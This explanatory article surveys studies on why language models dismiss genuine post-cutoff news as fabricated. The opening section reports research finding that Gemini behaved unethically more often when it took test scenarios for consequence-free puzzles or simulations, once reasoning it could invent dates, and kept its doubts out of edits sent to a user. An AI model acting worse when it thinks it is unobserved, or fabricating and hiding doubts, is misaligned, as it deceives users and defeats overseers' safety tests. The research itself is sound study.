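Another language model read Gemini's full traces and recorded whether Gemini treated the scenario as artificial and, if so, what purpose it assigned to the scenario. Overall, Gemini's rate of unethical behaviour was hardly lower when it clearly identified the setting as contrived. It behaved better than usual when it treated the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and worse than usual when it treated it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused the unethical actions in all three sets.

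In one remark from the simulation group, Gemini reasoned that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". If it mistook real search results for a simulation, it might also invent details missing from the news. In the February trace about the events of 2026, it considered searching and then extrapolating, which could have led it to present a forecast as news. But the user who published the trace reported reasonable answers and no invented events.

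The result may not apply directly to real conversations. Few of Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces fell into the simulation group, and the team disagreed about whether one of the published examples belonged there. The study also found an association between the belief and the conduct, but did not show that the belief caused the conduct. A scenario that feels like a puzzle may lead the model both to think it is a puzzle and to find a clever solution. These scenarios also really were artificial, and each included a temptation to cheat, whereas someone asking who leads a government department gives the model little reason to do so.

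This could be more serious when Gemini acts on a user's behalf, for example by filing records or sending emails. Google DeepMind warns that a model that slips easily into puzzle-solving may do the same in real use when a situation feels like a puzzle. An unexpected date could add to that feeling, but this is a guess, because the study did not vary the date or include real news.

Google could also test Blair's explanation by giving the same scenarios to successive versions of Gemini. A commenter on the study predicted that the model would mistake ethics tests for puzzles more and more often as its capabilities training continued.

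### Google's response and later models

Google acknowledged in its safety report, published the month Gemini 3 Pro launched, that the model sometimes recognised artificial environments, and said it would keep monitoring this. It was mainly concerned that a model might deliberately underperform in a safety test, and it found no examples of that. The closest thing to an official warning for people who use Gemini to follow the news is Google Cloud's advice about prompts that contradict the model's knowledge. In the discussion of the February traces, one participant asked why Google hadn't listed the problem as a known limitation at release.

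The evidence on later models is indirect. Gemini 3.1 Pro still tended to treat contrived scenarios as puzzles, but this doesn't show that it also dismisses genuine reports. For Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and lighter model in the same series, advice circulating among developers includes the instruction "Remember it is 2025 this year", which is meant to make the model use the right year in search queries. This suggests that an outdated sense of time can also cause a more ordinary problem, because a model that searches for last year's news may never find the report it would otherwise have dismissed.

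## Why does an unfamiliar name or event read as false and not merely unknown?

Gemini 3 classed GPT-5.2 as a "fictional projection". Its training data ended long before OpenAI released a model of that name, so it should have classed the name as unknown. Researchers have found several mechanisms that might turn "unknown" into "fictional", either by looking inside models or by giving them documents that contradict what they learned. They have shown some of these mechanisms by altering part of a model and seeing its answers change as predicted. The evidence for others is only suggestive, and a few are conjecture.

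### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

A model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Single numbers rarely mean much on their own, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. A person can often work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it.

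*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) applied this method to three small models, two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other, and found some that separated the two groups for all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan".

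These features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's influence from the weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

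Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs. The unknown-name feature responded to 53 per cent of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55 per cent in the larger one and 76 per cent in Llama. So a new name usually registers as unknown, but not always. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-name feature responded to another 6 per cent, so at least four in ten songs triggered neither feature. This may be partly because song titles often reuse everyday phrases or the titles of older songs.

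In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then traced how such features lead to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. Features related to sport pushed it towards naming a sport, but a group of features the researchers labelled "can't answer" outweighed them.

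This group of "can't answer" features appears to be on by default whenever a user makes a request, and familiar names switch it off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, and the model said basketball. The researchers then activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified" or "Hypothetical". "Hypothetical" is interesting because Gemini also talked of hypothetical scenarios, but it is one word from one experiment.

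Contrary to prediction, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers had to activate them much more strongly than normal, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Still, two teams using different models reached much the same result, so we can accept that, in small models, recognising a name helps control whether the model answers.

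That explains why a model declines to answer, but not why it would call a name, an article or an event fake.

### From "I can't answer" to "you are mistaken"

Lindsey and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are active both when the assistant says it has too little information and when it corrects or questions the premise of a user's question. If "I don't know who that is" and "there is no such person" draw on the same features, a model could shift from one to the other fairly easily. This work only suggests such a link, because the researchers described when the features are active but didn't test what makes the model choose one reply over the other.

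An example in the appendix to *Do I Know This Entity?* shows something like this shift. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma model where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, and gradually strengthened the unknown-name feature. With no intervention, the model made up an answer, Berlin. When the feature was moderately strengthened, it replied that it had no access to such details, and at a higher strength, that it couldn't find any information about him. As the strength increased further, it asked for "the correct spelling of the player's name", and then said that the user must mean Leo *Barnhart*, a professional soccer player.

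So a stronger "unknown" signal led the model to admit ignorance, and a still stronger one led it to correct a user who had made no mistake. This is limited evidence, because it comes from a single question and the corrections came at settings well above the range the researchers chose for their experiments. Some of those replies also begin with stray characters, which suggests that the intervention was starting to break the model.

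The same study also asked Gemma, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and repeated the question for many other names. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know, and changing the features shifted its answer only somewhat. The model therefore has an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, but it may not say so when asked. This is conjecture, but a chatbot that can't easily say it doesn't know a name may instead explain the name as a misspelling, a rumour or fiction.

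### When a report contradicts memory

An unfamiliar name can't explain why ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro, because its training data contained plenty about him. His familiarity may even have made the error more likely. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Recognising Karpathy's name had partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, although the model didn't know the answer. Recognising Maduro's name could similarly suppress a model's default caution and lead it to answer from its training data, in which he is still president.

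The result is a knowledge conflict, and whether the model accepts the new claim depends partly on how confident it is in its own answer and how much the claim differs from that answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both by asking six models 1,294 questions, with and without a document that contained the answer, and then altering the answer in the document by varying amounts. GPT-4o, for example, put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, at 20 milligrams, when the correct figure was 30. It accepted documents that said 30 or 45, but kept its answer of 20 when the document said 3 or 300. In a question about a tennis player's doubles partner, it accepted the false name "Sandra Gumulya" but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

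As in these examples, models generally accepted a document's claim less often when it was further from their own answer, and when they had given that answer a high probability. Both relationships are well established for 2024 models, at least on short factual questions.

A firm belief about the past can outweigh good evidence about the present. Suppose an article like the one about Harlan Bay is 50 times likelier to appear if Okafor is mayor than if she isn't. A reader who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that she had won should be about 97 per cent sure after reading it. A model that treats Brandt's term as permanent might start at 0.1 per cent, and the same article would raise that to only about 5 per cent. The results differ only because the first reader allowed for an election. A language model doesn't do this calculation, but a reader who did would show both of the patterns in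 *ClashEval*, because a claim starts with a lower probability when the reader's existing belief is firmer or the claim is further from it.

The models in *ClashEval* usually accepted what they read, though. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, they kept their answer in only 4 to 7 per cent of cases. Keeping an answer is different from calling the document fake, so these figures don't measure how often models wrongly flag true documents. The models more often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in the document. When the document was wrong and the model had been right, GPT-4o did this 61 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31 per cent. Wu and colleagues report that *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that models could be highly susceptible to a document or strongly biased towards their own knowledge, depending on how the researchers presented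 the material.

### Why believe an old document and doubt a new one?

More recent work also finds models trusting documents too much. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one genuine but outdated document. When the models were not told to trust the document, it overturned 30 per cent of the correct answers from Llama and 37 per cent of those from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Explicitly telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66 and 75 per cent. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Four open models followed up-to-date documents even more often, in 97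 to 100 per cent of trials.

This seems at first to conflict with chatbots dismissing the news. A model that gives up a correct medical answer because of one old document should readily accept a newspaper article.

The most likely explanation is that outdated guidance is familiar. It was once official, so it probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and a document that repeats it contradicts the current answer without seeming strange. A report that American soldiers have flown the president of Venezuela out of his country has no such history in the training data. Changes in medical guidance are also small and frequent, whereas a head of state's capture is far from anything the model would predict, and *ClashEval* suggests that this distance matters. The tasks also differ, since Ahmed and colleagues asked for the right answer to a question, which gives a model no particular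 reason to consider whether the document was forged. All of this fits the published results, but confirming it would require an experiment with old and new claims that are equally far from what the model would predict.

Another of their experiments helps explain why telling a model the date may not be enough. For 50 of the changes, the researchers showed each model the same old document twice, once with a current date on which the guidance still applied and once with a later one. The dates alone made little difference. Once they also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. To check that the models were using the current date, the researchers copied the activations at that date from one version of the prompt into the other. The model's preference between the two answers shifted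 accordingly, while a similar swap at the document's date, which was the same in both versions, had almost no effect.

So large models can apply an expiry date when given one, but they are bad at inferring that a statement may have expired. If the same is true of what a model remembers, a model that learned "Daniel Brandt is the mayor of Harlan Bay" without an expiry date could correctly give the month as November and still not infer that Brandt's term might be over. This is conjecture, because Ahmed and colleagues tested documents, not memories.

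### A new mayor and a new product

Okafor's victory contradicts what the model learned about Brandt being mayor, but a new product needn't contradict anything. GPT-5.2 can exist alongside GPT-4o, so nothing the model has learned about GPT-4o is evidence against it. At most, the model has learned a statement such as "OpenAI's newest model is o1", which goes out of date when a newer model is released.

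Gemini's traces suggest that chatbots can deny a claim even when it doesn't conflict with anything they remember. A new office-holder conflicts with the remembered name of the previous one, but Gemini also treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 as fictional, though it remembered nothing that contradicted their existence. To reject a product because it is missing from memory, a model has to treat its knowledge of the product range as complete, the way a company treats its payroll database as a full list of employees. Gemini may also have been reacting to the dates in those conversations, so its traces don't prove that a new name is enough by itself to cause a denial.

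Many news stories combine the two problems. A story about Harlan Bay, for example, puts an unfamiliar person in a position that the model associates with somebody else. In the Maduro case, however, every important name was familiar and only the event was new.

### Words for "false" in the middle layers

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) offers a way to check whether a model merely lacks information about a statement or actively marks it as false. Sutradhar and Roger wanted to make models believe invented facts, which is useful for safety tests, and needed to check whether a model that repeated an invented fact still treated it as false internally.

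Their method works roughly as follows:

1. They put a one-sentence statement into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers.
2. At each layer they translated the activations into words with a "Jacobian lens", a formula that approximates how the activations at that layer affect the model's eventual output. This gives a ranking of the words that the activations point towards.
3. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words were on a list of terms for falsity, with 15 in English ("false", "incorrect", "bogus" and so on) and 35 in Chinese, because Qwen's activations often point to Chinese words.
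4. They averaged the counts over the middle layers, from the 16th to the 28th.

In one version of the test, the researchers took the reading just after the statement, before the user had asked anything. The unmodified model averaged 0.534 falsity words per list of ten for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. The model thus registers many false statements as false while reading them, without being asked to check.

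The unmodified model was more accommodating in its answers. When it went along with one of the invented facts, it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt, even while words for falsity were surfacing in its middle layers. Gemini similarly kept its doubts out of the edits it sent to Blair. When a user pushed back twice, the unmodified model held on to the false statement in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations.

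The statements most relevant to news are those dated after the cutoff, which made up a quarter of the roughly 10,000 invented facts that Sutradhar and Roger drew from. In one, CERN announces in March 2026 that it has found a new fundamental force, the "chrono force", which acts only on particles moving faster than 0.9 times the speed of light. Because all of these statements were invented, we can't tell whether a genuine event from March 2026 would produce the same words. Sutradhar and Roger also report the falsity score as an average over all kinds of statement, so it could come mostly from obvious errors, such as the claim that light travels more slowly than sound.

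Sutradhar and Roger do report one difference in behaviour, which appeared when they trained versions of the model to treat whatever stood in a special slot in the prompt as its own knowledge. This worked least well for statements dated after the cutoff, because the model tended to say that they came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the model's lack of prior knowledge of the events. Such an answer was a failure for their purposes, but it would be the right way for a chatbot to respond to a news article. The result is also evidence against the idea that a gap in memory leads directly to denial, but the evidence is weak because these models had been through training that encouraged them to go along with the prompt.

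The falsity reading is a well-supported measurement in one small model. Sutradhar and Roger repeated some of their behavioural tests on other models, the largest with 27 billion weights, but they warn that more capable models have firmer prior beliefs and are better at noticing a conflict. It is less clear whether falsity words in the middle layers *cause* a denial. In one trained version, the model gave up a statement more readily when the statement had a higher falsity score, but another version showed no such relationship.

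### Real or fictional?

In another test, closer to the case of an unfamiliar name, they asked Qwen3-8B, "Is orrenite real or fictional?", started its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word being "real" or "fictional". The test used 24 invented names, including orrenite (a mineral), the Ondari River and a company called Quillon Dynamics, each paired with a real thing of the same kind. A further set used famous fictional names, such as Hogwarts.

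| Kind of name | Average probability of "real" |
|---|---|
| Real counterparts of the inventions | 0.946 |
| Invented names that the model had never met | 0.008 |
| Famous fiction | 0.002 |

The model's confidence that invented names such as orrenite were fictional was almost as high as its confidence that Hogwarts was. Its training data included a great deal about Hogwarts being fictional and presumably nothing about orrenite, so in this case the model treated an unfamiliar name as false and not merely unknown.

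However, the test compares only two words, and neither is "unknown". Many of the invented names also sound made up (the "Zarethian Accord of 1847" would make most people suspicious), while the real ones were mostly familiar to the model. The test lacks real names that the model has never seen, such as a company founded after its cutoff. Without them, we can't tell whether the model is reacting to unfamiliar names or correctly detecting made-up ones.

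Further training can greatly change this judgement. Sutradhar and Roger made 25 copies of the model and trained each on about 10,000 documents that treated a single false statement as true. On average, these copies gave the invented names a 34 per cent chance of being real, up from under 1 per cent, while their ratings of the real names hardly changed. The copies probably had no more information about orrenite than the original did, so a lack of information alone can't explain why the original was nearly certain that the invented names were fake. Whether a model treats an unfamiliar name as false also depends on how it was trained, and the training that made these copies less likely to reject unfamiliar names also made them more likely to accept invented ones.

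### What training rewards

Developers have good reason to teach a model to be wary of unfamiliar names, because a model that has only learned to continue text will guess. It will complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a sport, since such sentences normally end with one. Google's report on Gemma 2, as quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, states that training data encouraging refusals improved the model's factual accuracy, and Meta has described similar training for Llama 3.1. Gemma already had features for unknown names before its refusal training, which seems to have connected them to declining to answer.

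Training a model to correct false premises can also teach it to reject unfamiliar ones. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for correctly rejecting a premise, takes one away for wrongly rejecting one, and gives nothing for "I can't confirm this". Rejecting an unfamiliar premise then scores better on average than abstaining whenever more than half of such premises are false. More than half may well be false in a set of training questions, because question writers can easily invent false premises but can't include real events that haven't happened yet. The model would learn to handle unfamiliar premises from invented ones, with no practice on premises that are unfamiliar because they are new.

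Developers also have to deal with models that abandon correct answers too easily. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings and then had the user insist on a wrong answer, in up to four increasingly forceful messages. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, adopted the wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. Qwen 3.5 9B did so 55 per cent of the time, and two smaller Qwen models 83 and 90 per cent. A developer who sees such figures will want the model to keep its answer when a user pushes back. But an out-of-date model can't easily distinguish a user who insists that Maduro has been captured from one who insists on a wrong answer in a quiz.

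Training a model to correct false premises and resist pressure could therefore plausibly make it call more real news fake, but this is conjecture. To test it directly, researchers could give this training to only one of two copies of a model, then show both the same genuine reports from after the cutoff. The experiments on name recognition and on pressure from users don't make that comparison.

What a model learns about its own cutoff may also matter. GPT-4o's claim that there was "no public record" of the November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi was consistent with its official cutoff of October. Paleka and colleagues report that the model denied knowledge of anything from November onward. Its training can still include later information, because a stated cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, while the developer collects users' ratings of answers afterwards. A model that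 has learned that its cutoff is October might therefore deny having information about November even when it does.

GPT-4o gave its better answer after the system prompt moved the cutoff to November. It first wrote that there "was a planned meeting", then that the two men met on the 15th. The meeting was not announced until 8 November, so the model's training data might have included the announcement, or the answer might have been a guess based on October's speculation about a visit by Xi to the United States. The example suggests, but doesn't show, that a stated cutoff can keep a model from using information it learned in training.

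The opposite mismatch could be worse for readers of news. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has training data through July 2025, but its knowledge is reliable only through January. If such a model treated July as the limit of its reliable knowledge, it could take its lack of information about an event in May as evidence that the event never happened. If it used January instead, it would expect that information to be missing. This too is conjecture, but researchers could easily test it by varying the cutoff in the system prompt and asking about real events from the months in between.

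### A version number that looks like a typo

An invented example shows how these mechanisms combine. A developer asks a coding assistant whose training data ended in January 2025 to move an application from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. The assistant replies, "GPT-5.2 is not a valid model name, so I have kept GPT-4o." Gemini's real traces contain the same judgement about the same name.

Like "20 Angry Men", "GPT-5.2" looks like a well-known name with the wrong number in it. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature responded to the film title and might respond to a new version number in the same way, although they didn't test any. The assistant knows no fact that contradicts the new name, but it knows several similar names. Programmers often mistype names, and an assistant that catches the mistake is useful. Here, though, the name is correct, so the assistant replaces a valid instruction with an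 outdated one and blames the developer, as ChatGPT did when it told Wired's editor that there had been a mix-up.

Version numbers would suit an experiment because researchers can control how closely a new name resembles an old one. They could give an assistant the names of real products released after its training cutoff, some one digit away from a product in its training data and others entirely new, along with invented names of both kinds. If the assistant mostly "corrects" names that differ by a digit, the cause is probably its exposure to typos in training. If it rejects all the new names equally, unfamiliarity is enough to cause the rejection. Researchers could use the invented names to measure how many real errors the assistant would miss if it accepted whatever the developer typed.

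## How often do models call genuine news fabricated, and what changes the rate?

In direct tests, models call between about 1 and 68 per cent of genuine news fake, depending on the model, the kind of story and the question asked. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Zhang and Stadie used financial news from 2026, which was too recent for the models to know about. Huiqian Lai's *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* used celebrity stories from years before the models' training cutoffs.

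### Financial news from 2026

Zhang and Stadie studied how easily a fake article can mislead a system that searches the news to forecast share prices. They collected genuine financial news from four two-week periods between February and July 2026 and cut it into 220-word passages. They had another language model write reports of invented events, such as a $2.5 billion fine against Disney. The fakes had to resemble genuine passages in sentence length, punctuation and similar features, and one of the researchers read each of them.

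To test whether models could recognise the fakes, the researchers took 195 sets of five passages, one fake and four genuine in each set. They showed all 975 passages to four models, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated.

| Model | Genuine passages flagged | Fabricated passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.3% | 100% |
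| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.1% | 100% |
| All four | 45.7% | 97.9% |

The models caught almost every fake but also flagged nearly half of the genuine passages. Because there were four genuine passages for every fake, about two-thirds of the flags were wrong.

GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, had by far the lowest false-flag rate in this test. A greater tendency to accept passages as real explains only part of the difference, because GLM-5.3 Flash wrongly flagged about 170 fewer genuine passages than GPT-5.6 but missed only about 16 more fakes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged about 200 more genuine passages than GPT-5.6 and caught no additional fakes.

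Zhang and Stadie argue that a model can't check events after its cutoff, so it can't tell new genuine news from invented news. The models did lack the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked them about 20 events from 2026 without giving them any news to read, every model answered "unknown" to all 20. But missing knowledge can't explain why Claude flagged more than three times as many genuine passages as GLM, because GLM knew no more about those events than Claude did. The models seem to differ in how readily they call news fabricated when they don't know about the event.

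### What the prompt asked

The same models that had answered "unknown" about 2026 were not given that option when they judged the passages. They were told the current date and that the passage came from a news archive, then asked, "Is it fabricated (not a genuine published article)?" They had no search tool and had to answer true or false, with a reason of up to 30 words.

This wording rules out "unknown", and because it mentions only fabrication, a model could take it as a hint that something is wrong. It also tells the model to judge the content, and a model that can't check the event has little to go on except how plausible the story sounds and how it is written. The prompt left out the headline, date and outlet, which the models saw when they made forecasts. A 220-word excerpt from the middle of a story may also not look much like "a genuine published article".

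However, the prompt includes the statement that "dates up to today are expected". That should discourage models from treating 2026 as a sign of fiction, as Gemini 3 did, yet they still flagged nearly half of the genuine passages. We can't tell how much the wording contributed without repeating the test with a more neutral question, such as "Is this passage genuine, fabricated or impossible to judge?"

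### The same fakes in a forecasting task

The models were much less suspicious when they had to make a forecast. Zhang and Stadie gave a model five passages, with a fake article at the top, and asked for a share-price forecast with a short explanation. Gemini 3.7 Flash labelled the explanations, and one of the researchers checked a sample of the labels. The invented event was a stated reason for 95 per cent of the forecasts, and only 6 per cent of the explanations questioned whether it was real. In the researchers' rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, a commercial system in which ten copies of a model search and forecast separately, 4 per cent of the copies' explanations questioned the event.

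The contrast is clearest in Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged every fake when the researchers asked whether it was fabricated. But when the model had originally forecast the opposite of what a fake implied, it changed its forecast to match the fake 75 per cent of the time.

The forecasting prompt even warned that the evidence "may be incomplete or unreliable" and told the models to weigh it critically. But it also limited the explanation to two or three sentences, which left little room for doubts about sources. Gemini 3 sometimes omitted its doubts about the news from its answers, so the answers may understate the models' doubts.

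The AIA Forecaster's supervisor, which reads the ten forecasts and can run further searches, did comment on sources. In 29 per cent of the runs with a fake, it noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage, which is a sensible reason for caution. However, it could replace the average forecast only when it was highly confident in its own, which rarely happened.

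Zhang and Stadie did not count how often the explanations questioned genuine news, so the 4 to 6 per cent figure does not measure how often models call real news fake. Still, the result suggests that a user could get opposite reactions to the same article by asking "Is this fake?" in one chat and "What does this mean for Disney's shares?" in another.

### One fake in five

The models could also distinguish the fakes better than their true-or-false answers suggest. When the researchers told a model that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, it picked the right one in 94 per cent of the sets, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

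The models were good at finding the most suspicious passage in a set, but bad at deciding whether it was suspicious enough to call fake. The hint told them how many passages were fake, so they didn't have to make that decision. A chatbot reading the news has no such hint, and one of five articles will be the most suspicious even if all five are genuine.

The models also don't seem to have been detecting false facts. Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles. In a further test, GLM, GPT and Gemini flagged 35 per cent of these altered articles as fabricated, compared with 34 per cent of the ordinary genuine passages in the same series of tests. The false fact therefore made little or no difference. The 94 per cent probably reflects how the wholly invented articles were written, or how plausible their events sounded.

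### When software deletes what a model flags

A user can ignore a false flag, but an automatic filter may delete the article before anyone sees it. Zhang and Stadie tested such a filter with GLM, GPT and Gemini. Each model judged each of its five passages with the same prompt as before, the system removed those it flagged, and the model made its forecast from the rest.

The filter removed 99.7 per cent of the fakes. With the filter on, a fake reversed 23 per cent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, compared with 74 per cent without it. But the filter also removed 34 per cent of the genuine passages. When a genuine new article replaced the fake at the top, the filter deleted it 47 per cent of the time. In 5 per cent of cases the filter left no passages, and the model had to forecast from the question alone.

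By removing genuine news, the filter affected forecasts even when there was no fake news to catch. When the researchers classed forecasts as up, down or too small to act on, the filter changed 27 per cent of them. Much of this was ordinary variation, because rerunning the unfiltered system changed 18 per cent. The filter also made forecasts more cautious. Of those large enough to act on without the filter, only 37 per cent stayed large enough and pointed the same way with it. The researchers found no measurable loss of accuracy, but they caution that their test could not have detected a drop of a few points.

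An attacker can also get around the filter by altering one fact in a genuine article. Such articles reversed 32 per cent of opposing forecasts, whether the filter was on or off. Zhang and Stadie therefore combined the filter with a second defence. They split the archive into eight parts, made a separate forecast from each and took the median, so that one fake could influence at most one of the eight forecasts. The combination worked against four planted articles but not against sixteen copies of an altered one. It also discarded 39 per cent of the genuine passages it read, and it requires control of the archive, which a chatbot searching the open web does not have.

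### Old celebrity news

If models call new events fake only because those events are missing from their training data, they should make fewer mistakes about old ones. Lai's study tests this indirectly with 1,800 genuine articles from GossipCop, part of a fake-news dataset from 2020. The models all came out at least five years later, so recency can't explain their mistakes. Obscurity might, however, because a minor celebrity's divorce may barely appear in the training data.

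Lai divided the articles into 1,421 pieces of entertainment gossip and 379 of hard news. Since GossipCop is about celebrities, even its hard news is celebrity-related, with stories such as an arrest warrant for the actress Rose McGowan and the toxicology report on Prince. Lai's prompt was more neutral than Zhang and Stadie's, asking the model whether the article was "real or fake", but it also had no option for "can't tell".

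| Model | Genuine entertainment news flagged | Genuine hard news flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were more likely to call entertainment news fake, by margins too large to put down to chance. Claude and Gemini rarely flagged either kind. This doesn't prove that they were better at telling real news from fake, because DeepSeek is the only model for which Lai measured how many fakes it catches. It missed nearly half of a sample of 347.

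GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek called some of the same genuine stories fake. Both flagged 135 of the entertainment articles, compared with about 52 expected by chance. But about half of the articles each model flagged were flagged by that model alone.

DeepSeek's verdicts also didn't match its credibility scores well. It gave the entertainment articles an average score of 0.94 out of 1 but called 17.5 per cent of them fake. Even if every article it accepted scored 1, the ones it called fake must have averaged at least about 0.66. Either DeepSeek called many articles fake despite rating them fairly credible, or its score sometimes reflected confidence in the verdict instead of the article's credibility.

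### Is it the gossipy style?

Gossip often uses the emotional language that people associate with fake news, so Lai tested whether a more sober style would make models less likely to call genuine articles fabricated. DeepSeek rewrote 50 of the genuine entertainment articles as hard news, and all four models judged both versions.

Rewriting the stories didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek flagged five originals and five rewrites, but only two stories were in both groups. GPT-5.2 flagged 11 originals and 16 rewrites. It stopped flagging two stories once they were rewritten, but started flagging seven others. Claude went from one flag to two, and Gemini from none to one.

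However, rewriting also shortened the average article from 231 words to 139 and removed nearly half of its named people, places and organisations. Those names may have helped a model recognise a true story. The sober style could therefore have reduced the number of true stories flagged as fake while the missing detail increased it, but style alone is unlikely to explain the flags.

Lai also read the one-sentence reasons that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 of their false flags:

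- In 29 cases, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify.
- In 21 cases, it distrusted entertainment journalism in general.
- In 6 cases, it gave both reasons.
- In the remaining 29, its reason was something else or unclear.

Calling a divorce fake because outsiders can't check it is much like calling an election fake because it took place after the model's training cutoff. The counts are only a rough guide, though, because one person coded the sample and Lai did not choose it to be representative. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the reason, so the model may have been justifying an answer it had already given.

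### Asking again, or asking an expert

DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai gave it the 249 entertainment articles it had wrongly flagged, with the same prompt, its verdict changed for 94 of them, or 37.8 per cent. Lai had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so the same article should in principle have received the same verdict every time.

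The overall false-flag rate may not have fallen by that much, because Lai did not rerun the articles that DeepSeek had accepted. If the rate stayed the same, a rerun would have falsely flagged about 8 per cent of those. DeepSeek may instead have been more lenient in the second session. Either way, a single verdict on an article is weak evidence, because a user who asks again may get a different answer.

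Lai then tried to reduce the false flags by changing the prompt. The most successful version told the model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and should judge the article "based solely on its specific claims". Lai compared this with the neutral prompt in the same session, using the 155 articles that DeepSeek still flagged. With the expert prompt, DeepSeek accepted 77 of them, about half. It did not become noticeably worse at detecting fake articles, catching 54 per cent of them compared with 51 per cent under the neutral prompt. Because DeepSeek's answers were unstable, some of the 77 might have changed anyway, so the prompt's real effect may be smaller.

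The expert role did not help GPT-5.2. In a pilot with 44 articles, it wrongly flagged 33 under the neutral prompt. In the expert role, it accepted three of those but flagged seven it had previously accepted. Lai also tried reminding it that celebrity events can often be verified through public records and official statements. It then accepted two of the articles it had flagged and flagged eight others. The pilot was small, but its results give no reason to think that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

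### Is Claude trusting or suspicious?

A reader who saw only Lai's study would conclude that Claude hardly ever doubts genuine news, while Zhang and Stadie's would suggest that it doubts most of it. Both results can be right, because the studies tested different Claude models under very different conditions:

| | Lai | Zhang and Stadie |
|---|---|---|
| Claude model | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
| Question | Real or fake? | Is it fabricated? |
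| Text | Whole articles | 220-word passages |
| Subject | Celebrities | Companies and markets |
| Date | Long before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| Genuine items flagged | 1.3% to 1.5% | 68.1% |

Any of these differences could have raised the rate, and the studies can't separate the effect of recency from the effects of the others. Google's models show a similar jump, from about 1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 53 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI's rate rose less steeply, from between 12 and 21 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 42 per cent for GPT-5.6.

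For the same reason, these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, OpenAI had the model that most often called genuine news fabricated in Lai's test and the one that did so least often in Zhang and Stadie's. Neither study tested a company's whole range of models or used the consumer apps, which have their own system prompts and search tools.

Researchers could settle what happened with Claude by giving both models the same old and new articles, using both prompts, and calculating the false-flag rate for each combination. A rise mainly with the new articles would suggest that recency was the cause, while a rise mainly with Zhang and Stadie's prompt would suggest that the wording was.

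### Before and after the cutoff

In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a single prompt to ask seven models to judge short claims as true, false or unknown. Many of the claims came from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. To measure the effect of the knowledge cutoff, they compared results on claims from before 2024 with results on claims from 2025.

The first two columns of figures show how closely a model's verdicts matched the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The remaining columns show how often the model answered "unknown".

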